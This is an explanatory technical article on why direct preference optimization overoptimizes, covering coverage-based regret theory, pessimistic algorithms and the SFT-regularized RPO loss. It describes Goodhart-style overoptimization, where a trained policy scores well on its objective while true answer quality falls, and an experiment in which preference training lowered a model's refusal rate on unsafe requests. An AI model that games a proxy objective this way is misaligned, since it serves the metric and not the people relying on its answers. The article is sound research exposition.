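# Pessimistic and SFT-regularized preference objectives: can changing the loss stop direct preference optimization from overoptimizing?

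## What does direct preference optimization learn, and how can it make a model worse?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has picked the better answer in each pair. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. Developers now use DPO widely, but past some point, further training can lower the quality of the answers while the training loss keeps improving. Several research groups have proposed modified losses to prevent this, most of which build in caution about responses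 that the data do not cover.

### Policies, preferences and the shared objective

A language model takes a prompt x and assigns a probability to every possible response y. It produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny for an answer of several hundred tokens. Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as π(y|x). Preference training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a model that has just been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate good example answers. The data are a fixed list of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

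The Bradley-Terry model links these choices to a numerical reward. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under this model, a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these chances, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward. They also provide no direct information about a response that appears in no comparison.

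RLHF and DPO start from the same objective, which is to earn high reward without moving far from the reference policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts weight on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The KL-regularized objective is then to choose the π that maximizes

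(average of r(x, y) under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The parameter β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for departing from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only near the responses used to fit it, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### Deriving the loss

For any reward function, the KL-regularized objective has an exact solution:

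π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum over all responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it for a real language model, because there are far too many possible responses. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

So one can start from a policy and work back to the reward function for which it would be optimal. That function is the policy's implicit reward: β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model removes Z(x), which is the same for both responses and cancels in the subtraction. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

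L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

Minimizing it is ordinary classification. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training.

In this loss, a smaller β means the policy must move further from the reference policy to express a given preference. For the predicted probability that y_w wins to be 73%, the quantity inside σ has to be 1. With β = 0.1, the odds of y_w against y_l must then be about 22,000 (e^10) times what they were under the reference policy. With β = 0.01, the factor is e^100.

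The gradient for each pair pushes log π(y_w|x) up and log π(y_l|x) down, with a weight that is largest when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that β changes the size of this push but never its direction. β does not keep the probabilities of other responses from changing. RLHF, by contrast, applies the KL penalty to responses that the policy itself generates, including ones that no annotator has seen.

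### Overoptimization is not ordinary overfitting

The term overoptimization comes from work on RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score while optimizing against the second model. Because the second model is an imperfect proxy, pushing its score too high can lower the gold score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. DPO has no separate proxy, so overoptimization in DPO means that true response quality falls while the training loss, or the implicit reward, keeps improving.

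The original DPO paper left open whether a slight late dip in one of its dialogue experiments was due to overoptimization. A year later, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality does rise and then fall, and that in loosely constrained runs the fall came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The risk remains with newer models. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters over a grid of learning rates and values of β. With the worst settings, the trained models performed worse than the SFT models they started from.

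An overfitted model has learned the noise in its training examples and does worse on new examples from the same source, so testing it on a held-out set reveals the problem. The same test can miss overoptimization. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call overoptimization a "causal or counterfactual phenomenon" because training changes which responses the model gives, and the dataset doesn't include human judgements of the new ones. A model could predict every held-out comparison correctly and still write bad answers if the comparisons included no answers of that kind. Huang and colleagues support this explanation by noting that collecting new judgements during training reduces overoptimization.

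The measurements fit this account, but they do not separate it from plain overfitting. In Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward at classifying preferences had little or no correlation with how often the model's summaries won. Mahadik and colleagues found that the run with the lowest validation loss was not close to the best at any model size. For the smallest model, that run scored worst in the grid on chat benchmarks.

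### A case with three responses

A toy example makes the gap in the loss concrete. Liu and colleagues adapted it from Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* There is no prompt, and there are only three possible responses: a, b and c. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which a beats b. Since the reference probabilities of a and b are equal, they cancel, and the DPO loss becomes

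log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β).

This loss reaches its minimum of zero when π(b) = 0, for any positive β and any positive π(a). Response c does not appear in the formula. It receives whatever probability a does not, and the split between them does not affect the loss.

| Policy | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | DPO loss | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.675 |
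| All weight on a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Solution given by Liu and colleagues | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nearly all weight on c | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

Three of these policies have a perfect loss. One is the best possible policy, and the other two are worse than the model that training started from. Any solution with π(a) below 0.675 is worse than that starting model, so a better fit to the one comparison does not show that the policy has improved.

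For the policy that splits its probability evenly between a and c, the implicit reward of c exceeds that of a by β log 4.5, or 0.15 when β = 0.1, even though c has the lowest true reward of the three responses. The single comparison does not contradict this reward function, because it carries no information about c.

Returning to RLHF would not by itself solve the problem. In Xu and colleagues' original version of the example, the reference policy gave c a probability of zero, so the KL penalty ruled it out, while the DPO loss still allowed a policy that gave it 0.9. But once c has a reference probability of 0.1, a reward model that overrates it by enough will lead RLHF to the same bad policy. Xu and colleagues say the root cause is the narrow coverage of the preference data, and argue that DPO is more vulnerable because it lacks the KL penalty on the policy's own samples.

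The trouble can arise even when the loss does not drive b all the way to zero. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using a loss whose minimum lies at a finite preference, with the label treated as wrong one time in eleven. With β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one, the minimum requires the chosen response to be 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet that condition, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last number, which would give a ratio of 5.) The minimum fixes only the ratio, so both probabilities can rise or shrink towards zero together.

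### From what the loss permits to what training does

The example shows what the loss permits, but training may not lead there. If each of the three responses had its own adjustable score, gradient descent on this loss would raise the score of a, lower the score of b and leave the score of c unchanged. The probability of c would then shrink, and training would move toward the best policy. The danger arises because a neural network uses the same parameters for all responses, so an update on one pair also changes the scores of other responses.

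*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains one way this happens. A language model scores each candidate token by comparing an internal vector with that token's own vector. A DPO step moves the internal vector along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the remainder can point towards a token with an entirely different meaning.

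They tested this on a single prompt with one-token answers, about the simplest setting available. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. The effect also appeared in a more realistic task. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on preferences for refusing unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the chosen refusals to answers that complied.

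In other experiments, probability moved to responses outside the data. Xu and colleagues trained a small network on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and DPO raised the probability of some responses that the data did not cover, in one region from 0.11 to 0.23. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related pattern in which the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely while probability concentrates on outputs the model already favoured.

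### Falling likelihood of chosen responses

Many researchers have noticed that the chosen responses themselves become less likely during DPO training, an effect Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. The refusal experiment shows that this can be a sign of failure, but it is an unreliable guide to quality.

Some of the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses follows mathematically from any change to the model. If the reference policy has learned to imitate the chosen responses, they are roughly samples from it, so the average of log(π/π_ref) over them is about −KL(π_ref ‖ π). This average is zero at the start of training and becomes negative when the model changes, even if the change is an improvement. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this average and found that win rates first rose as it fell, and declined only beyond a threshold.

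Where the lost probability goes also matters. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. In one of their runs, Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No" and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the gain went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Benign displacement has even more room to occur with longer answers, since a good answer has many good paraphrases. In the three-response case, if c were a rewording of a with the same true reward, every split of probability between them would be equally good.

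In long responses, a few tokens can account for much of the drop in the response's probability. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) measured how much DPO changed the log-probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigns to each token. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell most in a response typically fell by about 10. Since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, one such token makes the whole response over 20,000 times less likely. Im and colleagues use this to explain how DPO can improve a model's answers while making the chosen responses less probable.

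Quality can also fall while the chosen response becomes more likely. In the solution that Liu and colleagues give for the three-response case, the probability of a rises from 0.45 to 0.5, but the average true reward drops from 0.675 to 0.5 because c gains far more probability than a. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found in experiments that raising the likelihood of better completions did not consistently improve performance, and that the best model had not maximized the gap between the likelihoods of better and worse completions.

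## What would a guarantee against overoptimization have to say?

Offline reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn good decisions from a fixed dataset. Researchers in that field encountered overoptimization before DPO existed. Their standard guarantee against it is a theorem that bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of some other policy in true reward, and they state how the bound depends on what the data contain.

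### Regret and coverage

J(π) denotes the average true reward of a policy π's responses. The regret of a learned policy π̂ against a comparator policy π* is J(π*) − J(π̂). The comparator can be any policy, including the best possible one or the model before preference training. A typical theorem bounds the regret, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of n preference pairs, by a number that shrinks as n grows. Theorists still use regret as a measure. For example, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate ways of training reward models.

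Such a bound is harder to get than its counterpart in supervised learning, a contrast that Jiang and Xie (2025) draw in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. The error rate of any fixed classifier on 10,000 held-out examples is within 1.4 percentage points of its true error rate 95% of the time. But how much we can learn about a policy π from the data depends on how far π is from π_data, the distribution that generated the data.

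The coverage coefficient measures this:

C^π = average of π(y|x)/π_data(y|x) over responses drawn from π.

It enters the bounds through a short calculation. Suppose a learned reward function has a root-mean-square error of ε on responses drawn from π_data. To find its average error on responses drawn from π, weight each data response by π/π_data. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits that average error to √(C^π) · ε. So the coefficient is the exchange rate between accuracy on the data and accuracy on the policy's own responses. (Up to constants, it is the chi-squared divergence between π and π_data.)

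The three-response example illustrates the size of the numbers. In the middle column below, π_data gives responses a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. In the right column, c is rarer, and the probabilities are 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001.

| Policy | C^π when π_data(c) = 0.1 | C^π when π_data(c) = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as π_data | 1 | 1 |
| All weight on a | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Half on a, half on c | 3.1 | 250.5 |
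| All weight on c | 10 | 1,000 |

The coefficient C is never below 1, and it is infinite if π can give a response that π_data never gives. Many regret bounds scale as √(C/n), where n is the number of examples, so a policy with a coefficient of 1,000 needs about 500 times as much data as one with a coefficient of 2 to get the same bound. Some papers use the largest ratio instead of the average, which is a stricter condition. These bounds don't establish whether the coefficient is small enough in practice for real text.

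### Whose coverage counts

Let Ĵ(π) be the learner's estimate of J(π). The regret is the sum of three differences:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first term in the sum is the amount by which the learner underestimates the comparator, and the last is the amount by which it overestimates the policy it chooses, π̂. The middle term is zero or negative because a greedy learner picks the policy with the highest estimate. Good coverage of the comparator keeps the first term small, but the last term depends on coverage of π̂, which could be any policy.

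Greedy choice also makes the overrating worse. For a policy fixed in advance, errors in the estimates tend to cancel out, but a learner that takes the maximum over many noisy estimates favours those that are too high, because the same data determine both the errors and the choice. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this dependence a spurious correlation.

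Greedy methods therefore have an all-policy guarantee, in which the regret depends on the largest C^π of any policy the learner could output. In the right column of the table, this maximum is 1,000, even if the comparator puts all its weight on a and has a coefficient of 2.

Pessimism removes the overrating by replacing each estimate with a lower bound that holds for all policies at once with high probability. The learner then picks the policy with the highest lower bound, π̂. Since the score of π̂ is no higher than its true value, its regret against the comparator π* is at most the amount by which π* is underrated. That amount is at most twice the margin of error for π*. This is a single-policy guarantee, because the regret bound depends on C^π* and not on any other policy's coverage.

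This is the closest the theory comes to a guarantee against overoptimization. If the comparator is π_data, its coefficient is 1, so the learned policy cannot be much worse than the policy that produced the data, however poorly the data cover other responses. It also cannot be much worse than any other policy that the data cover well, and some of these may be much better than π_data. Huang and colleagues assume that the preference pairs are sampled from the reference policy, in which case training cannot leave the model much worse than it started. If the pairs came from other models, the data may cover the reference policy poorly, and the guarantee then applies only to policies close to those other models.

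The guarantee has limits even when its assumptions hold. It applies to average quality across prompts, so quality can still fall on some of them. It usually applies to the policy that exactly optimizes the stated objective, but a real training run stops before reaching that policy. It also doesn't ensure improvement when the data contain only poor responses.

### Greedy and pessimistic choice in a bandit

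A bandit is a decision problem with a fixed set of options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward. It is the simplest setting in which greedy choice fails. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu et al., 2021) describes a bandit in which the best arm always gives 0.5, and every other arm gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the data contain 990 tries of the best arm and one try of each of ten bad arms. There is a 94% chance that at least one bad arm gave 1. Any arm that did has an average of 1 in the data, so a greedy learner picks a bad arm.

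The pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty from each arm's average. For an arm tried N times, Rashidinejad and colleagues use

penalty = √( log(2 × number of arms/δ) / (2N) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true mean is then above its average minus its penalty. For the eleven arms here and δ = 0.05:

| Arm | Tries | Average in the data | Penalty | Lower bound | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
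| Best arm | 990 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Bad arm that paid once | 1 | 1.00 | 1.74 | −0.74 | 0.25 |

Picking the highest lower bound selects the best arm.

More data does not necessarily fix the greedy rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size of 500 tries or more, there is a bandit in which the best arm accounts for over 90% of the data and the greedy rule still loses almost 0.3 on average. The pessimistic rule's regret shrinks like √(C/N), up to a logarithmic factor, where N is now the total number of tries and C is the comparator arm's coverage coefficient. When the best arm makes up half the data or less, no method can beat this rate in the worst case, again up to logarithmic factors.

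Huang and colleagues ask whether language models overoptimize because the preference data contain too little information to avoid it, or because existing algorithms use the data poorly. In the bandit, at least, the problem is the algorithm, since the two rules use the same data.

Pessimism can make the rule miss the best arm. If the dataset also held ten tries of an arm with a true mean of 0.6, the highest of all, that arm's penalty would be over 0.5 and the rule would usually pass over it. Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that with no penalty the rule is greedy, and with a very large one it picks the arm that appears most often, which is imitation. When the best arm makes up more than half the data, imitation is the better method, and its expected regret falls exponentially with the number of tries. No single penalty setting is optimal for both that kind of data and less favourable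 data.

Learners that can run new experiments instead add a bonus to arms they have rarely tried, because trying them yields information. Jin and colleagues showed that flipping the sign of this bonus is enough for offline problems with many successive decisions. Their regret bound includes only the uncertainty along the path the optimal policy would take. They also proved that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than factors of the feature dimension and the number of steps.

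### Pessimism for preference data

The data in both of those papers record a numerical reward for each action. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) extended pessimism to comparisons. They assume that the true reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of d numbers describing the prompt and response, and θ is an unknown list of weights. For example, φ could be the output of a pretrained model with its last layer removed. Fitting θ by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model then amounts to training only the last layer of a reward model.

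The fit is accurate only for feature differences that the comparisons display often. Zhu and colleagues prove that choosing the best response under the fitted reward can therefore fail, using an example with four responses. (They use three features, but the third is zero for every response.)

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| y₂ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| y₃ | (0, 0) | 0 |
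| y₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The data contain n − 1 comparisons of y₁ with y₂ and one comparison of y₂ with y₃. y₂ is worse than y₃ but wins that comparison with a probability of 27%. When it wins, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, and the greedy learner picks y₁ or y₂, which are both worse than y₄ by at least 1. Adding comparisons of y₁ with y₂ doesn't help, because both responses have the same first feature. The average regret stays above 0.1 for every n.

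The pessimistic algorithm has four steps.

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood, and compute the matrix Σ, the average over compared pairs of the feature difference times its own transpose. Σ is large in the directions that the data test often.
2. Form a confidence set of all θ for which (θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) is below a threshold of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. A small λ keeps the matrix invertible and adds a little to the threshold.
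3. Score each policy by its lowest average reward over all θ in this set.
4. Return the policy with the highest score.

For linear rewards, the minimum in step 3 equals the estimated reward minus a penalty that grows when the policy's features point in directions the data rarely cover. Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so the score measures reward relative to a baseline feature vector. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

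If y₃ is the baseline in the example, its score is zero. If the confidence set also contains the true weights, y₁ scores at most −0.9 and y₂ at most −1. The algorithm therefore picks y₃ or y₄, and with enough data it picks y₄. No comparison includes y₄, but it differs from y₃ in the same way that y₁ differs from y₂, and that difference is tested in n − 1 comparisons. The guarantee therefore requires data that covers the features rather than each individual response. This is a much weaker requirement, but it depends on the true reward being linear in φ.

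Zhu and colleagues bound the regret by a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), multiplied by a factor that measures how poorly the data cover the comparator's features. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. A response that is far better than its rival wins almost every comparison, so it is hard to estimate the size of the gap from the data.

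### Why DPO lacks a single-policy guarantee

Zhu and colleagues' counterexample is about a fitted reward model, not DPO. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyses DPO itself, assuming that the preference pairs come from the reference policy. Its condition is global coverage, which means that no policy gives any response more than C_glo times its reference probability. A policy can put all its probability on one response, so every response must have a reference probability of at least 1/C_glo.

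The analysis makes a strong assumption about DPO's success on the data, namely that its implicit reward matches the true reward with a mean squared error of at most ε on responses drawn from the reference policy. Under global coverage, DPO then falls short of the best value of the KL-regularized objective by at most the order of C_glo √ε. Without global coverage, some policy that meets the same accuracy condition has an objective value of minus infinity.

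The proof again uses three responses, with a reference policy that gives c a probability of zero. The optimal policy divides all its weight between a and b. Lowering the implicit rewards of a and b by √ε each still satisfies the accuracy condition, but it multiplies their probabilities by e^(−√ε/β) and gives the rest to c. When √ε is 0.01, c receives 9.5% of the probability if β is 0.1 and 63% if β is 0.01. Unlike Xu and colleagues' earlier example, this one doesn't need labels that never vary or very large errors in the implicit reward.

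The failure is real but narrower than "minus infinity" suggests, because the infinite loss comes from the KL penalty on a response that the reference policy never gives. Measured by true reward alone, the loss in the 9.5% case is at most 9.5% of the gap between the best and worst responses. A language model also gives every response some positive probability, so C_glo is finite for real models, but it can be far too large for the bound to be useful. The proof shows only that a bad policy can satisfy the accuracy condition, not that training would find it.

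RLHF has a better guarantee in this analysis. If the reward model's outputs stay within ±R′, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β, and the data need to cover only policies within that distance. This is still weaker than a single-policy guarantee, because the data can cover a policy very poorly even when its KL divergence is small. Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to a response with a reference probability of one in ten billion, and otherwise matches the reference policy. Its KL divergence is about 0.17, but its coverage coefficient is about a million. Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty cannot achieve a meaningful single-policy guarantee.

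They also tested whether penalizing the policy's own samples helps in practice. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty on freshly generated responses to the DPO loss and needs no new labels. In their 2024 experiments, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with HyPO to summarize Reddit posts won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, and its KL divergence from the reference policy was 49. With DPO, the figures were 44.4% and 69. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 8.10 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. These results fit the theory. Unlike DPO, however, HyPO has to generate text during training.

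### Why these algorithms could not run on language models

By 2023, there were pessimistic algorithms for preference data with the right kind of guarantee, but nobody could apply them faithfully to a language model. Zhu and colleagues say that their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward is a neural network.

One obstacle is describing the confidence set, the set of reward functions consistent with the data. With linear rewards, it is an ellipsoid that a single matrix describes. For a network with billions of weights, it has no such description. A developer could freeze the network's features and use the linear formula, but the guarantee would then require the true reward to be linear in those features.

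The max-min problem can also be hard to solve. Without a formula for the minimum, the learner must search for the least favourable reward function each time the policy changes. Zhan and colleagues published an algorithm in 2023 that uses this approach to achieve a single-policy guarantee for more general rewards, but Song and colleagues describe it as computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models.

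Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each response's reward would avoid the search, but it requires a way to compute the penalty. Counts are useless for long responses, since almost every possible response appears in the data once or never. Jin and colleagues' theorem holds for any penalty that bounds the estimation error for every possible action at once, but no practical method is known to provide such a bound for a large network. Huang and colleagues suggest that measuring this uncertainty efficiently and turning it into something a learner can use may be the greatest barrier to pessimism in language models.

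Zhu and colleagues suggested that a KL penalty for moving away from the original policy, which OpenAI used in training InstructGPT, could serve as a practical substitute. Analyses by Song and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues indicate that this penalty is too weak to do so. A usable method would need a loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimize, like DPO's, but whose minimizer is provably pessimistic.

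## Why would adding a supervised likelihood term to DPO act as pessimism, and does the proof hold for neural networks?

The pessimistic algorithms of 2023 lacked a loss that ordinary training could minimize, and Liu and colleagues derived one in 2024. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), adds a small multiple of the supervised fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss. The added term is the negative log-probability of responses the model should imitate, usually the chosen responses in the preference data. It takes almost no extra computation because the DPO loss already needs those log-probabilities.

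Earlier work had combined supervised and preference losses without a theory of why that should help. Liu and colleagues derived the supervised term from a pessimistic objective and proved a single-policy guarantee. One step of their proof requires a property that neural networks are not known to have, and Huang and colleagues showed that the guarantee can fail without it.

### A penalty in place of a confidence set

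Zhu and colleagues' algorithm scores a policy by its lowest average reward over all reward functions that fit the data well enough. Liu and colleagues remove the cut-off. Their minimum runs over every reward function r in some class, and each one pays a price for fitting the comparisons badly:

score(π) = min over r of { η · [average of r under π − average of r under π_base − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r) }.

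L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the preference labels under the Bradley-Terry model, the same loss developers use to fit a reward model. The learner returns the policy with the highest score, so this is a max-min problem.

Suppose a policy relies on a response that appears in no comparison. Some reward function in the class probably assigns that response a very low reward and still fits the data as well as any other, so the policy gets a low score. If the policy instead relies on responses that often won their comparisons, any reward function that assigns them low rewards has a large L(r), so the score stays high. The parameter η sets the relative weight of the two parts, and a larger η makes the objective more pessimistic.

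π_base is a baseline policy, which plays the same role as the baseline feature vector in Zhu and colleagues' algorithm. Without it, the minimum could fall simply by lowering the reward of every response equally. The KL term does not involve r and has no influence on which reward function is the least favourable. Liu and colleagues include it because it makes the next steps possible.

### From two nested searches to one loss

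In this form, every candidate policy needs its own search over reward functions. Three steps turn the problem into a loss for a language model.

1. Swap the order. Replace "max over π of min over r" with "min over r of max over π".
2. Solve for the policy. With r fixed, the best policy is π_r, the closed-form solution from the derivation of DPO, and its KL-regularized value is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts. Only the search over r remains:

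   min over r of { η · average of [β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀)] + L(r) }, with y₀ drawn from π_base.

3. Substitute the implicit reward, r(x, y₀) = β log(π_r(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)) + β log Z(x). Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO. What remains of the bracket is −β log π_r(y₀|x), plus a term in π_ref that training cannot change. L(r) becomes the DPO loss.

The result is

L_RPO = L_DPO − ηβ · (average of log π(y₀|x) over responses y₀ drawn from π_base).

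The pessimism appears in the second step. On average, β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀) is the improvement over the baseline that the best policy would achieve if r were the true reward. RPO therefore favours reward functions for which this improvement is small. When the improvement is large, the optimal policy for r seldom gives the baseline's responses, so penalizing the improvement is the same as raising the likelihood of those responses.

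With η = 0 this is DPO, and with a very large η it is imitation of the baseline policy.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward function and that all rewards lie between 0 and R. It measures coverage of a comparator π* by a coefficient C. For each reward function in the class, take its average error on the difference in reward between a response from π* and one from π_base, and divide by its root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. C is the largest of these ratios. Liu and colleagues then set

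η = √(24 log(M/δ)/n) / (1 + e^R)² and β = 1/√n,

and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the max-min policy π̂ satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ √6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √(log(M/δ)) + 4 KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ] / (4√n).

M is the number of reward functions in the class. For an infinite class, M is the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within order 1/n.

As in other pessimistic proofs, the score does not overestimate π̂, apart from terms that reflect sampling error and the KL penalty, so the proof still has to bound how far a reward function can underestimate π*. A function with a root-mean-square error of Δ on the data can underestimate π* by at most CΔ, but its fit to the data worsens in proportion to Δ². When Δ is large, the worse fit therefore outweighs the underestimate. The best trade-off between the two adds a term proportional to C²η to the bound, and sampling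 error adds another proportional to 1/(ηn).

The bound contains C² because the theorem's choice of η does not depend on C. Dividing η by C would make the main term linear in C, but developers do not know C.

This C is the ratio of an average error to a root-mean-square error, so it differs from the coverage coefficient C^π in the previous section. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives C² ≤ C^π* when the baseline is π_data and each pair consists of two independent draws from π_data. So the regret grows like C^π*/√n, and the data needed for a given regret grow with the square of C^π*. In their detailed comparison of methods, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, put the requirement at the fourth power. That figure comes from treating the two coefficients as the same number, and it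 looks too high.

The factor (1 + e^R)² is about 14 for R = 1 and about 445 for R = 3. Much of its size comes from a loose step in the proof, which uses 1/(1 + e^R)² as a lower bound on the slope of σ between −R and R. The smallest slope on that interval is actually e^R times larger, and using it reduces the factor for R = 3 to about 22. The factor is still exponential in R, which *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes as an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model.

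With R = 1, C = 2, δ = 0.05, rewards between 0 and 1, and a class of only 1,000 reward functions, the bound is 0.54, excluding the KL term, for 60,000 preference pairs, roughly the size of the UltraFeedback dataset that Liu and colleagues trained on. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 1.8 million pairs. A language model can represent vastly more than 1,000 reward functions, so the theorem describes how regret scales but doesn't give a useful numerical bound for a real training run.

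Liu and colleagues also extend the guarantee to new prompts. Regret against the best possible policy then grows by a factor of at most the largest ratio between a prompt's probability in the new distribution and in the training distribution. They argue that this ratio is moderate for two chat benchmarks by plotting prompt embeddings, which show the benchmark prompts overlapping with the training prompts. This is weak evidence because the plots reduce 1,536 dimensions to two.

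### Choosing the baseline policy

The data must cover both the baseline and the comparator, because the score depends on the difference between them. Liu and colleagues recommend using the distribution of chosen responses as the baseline. If the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from π_data, this distribution gives any response at most twice its probability under π_data, so the baseline's coverage coefficient is at most 2, whatever the annotators prefer.

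The reference model's own responses are another option, but they are riskier when the preference data came from other models, because that data may cover those responses poorly.

Barla and colleagues argue that using the chosen responses amounts to assuming knowledge of π_data, which developers lack when the responses come from proprietary models. This objection seems overstated for RPO, because computing its loss requires only samples from the baseline, which the dataset supplies, and not the baseline's probabilities. The theorem assumes an exact average over the baseline, whereas training averages over the chosen responses in the dataset. By a standard argument, the resulting error should also shrink like 1/√n.

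A mismatch between π_data and π_ref still matters because the bound also includes KL(π* ‖ π_ref). The guarantee is therefore weak against a comparator whose responses are unlikely under π_ref, even if the data cover that comparator well.

### How the term changes the gradient

With the chosen responses as the baseline, each preference pair moves the model in the direction

β · [ (s + η) ∇log π(y_w|x) − s ∇log π(y_l|x) ],

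where s = σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). In DPO, η is zero, and β and s only rescale the step. A positive η makes the push on the chosen response stronger than the push on the rejected one, which changes the direction of the step.

The size of the change depends on how well the model already separates the pair. At the start of training, s is 0.5. With η = 0.005, which Liu and colleagues used in their main experiments, the upward push is then only 1% stronger than the downward push. When s has fallen to 0.005, it is twice as strong. As s approaches zero, DPO's update on the pair vanishes, while RPO keeps raising the chosen response with weight ηβ. The term therefore matters most late in training, on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

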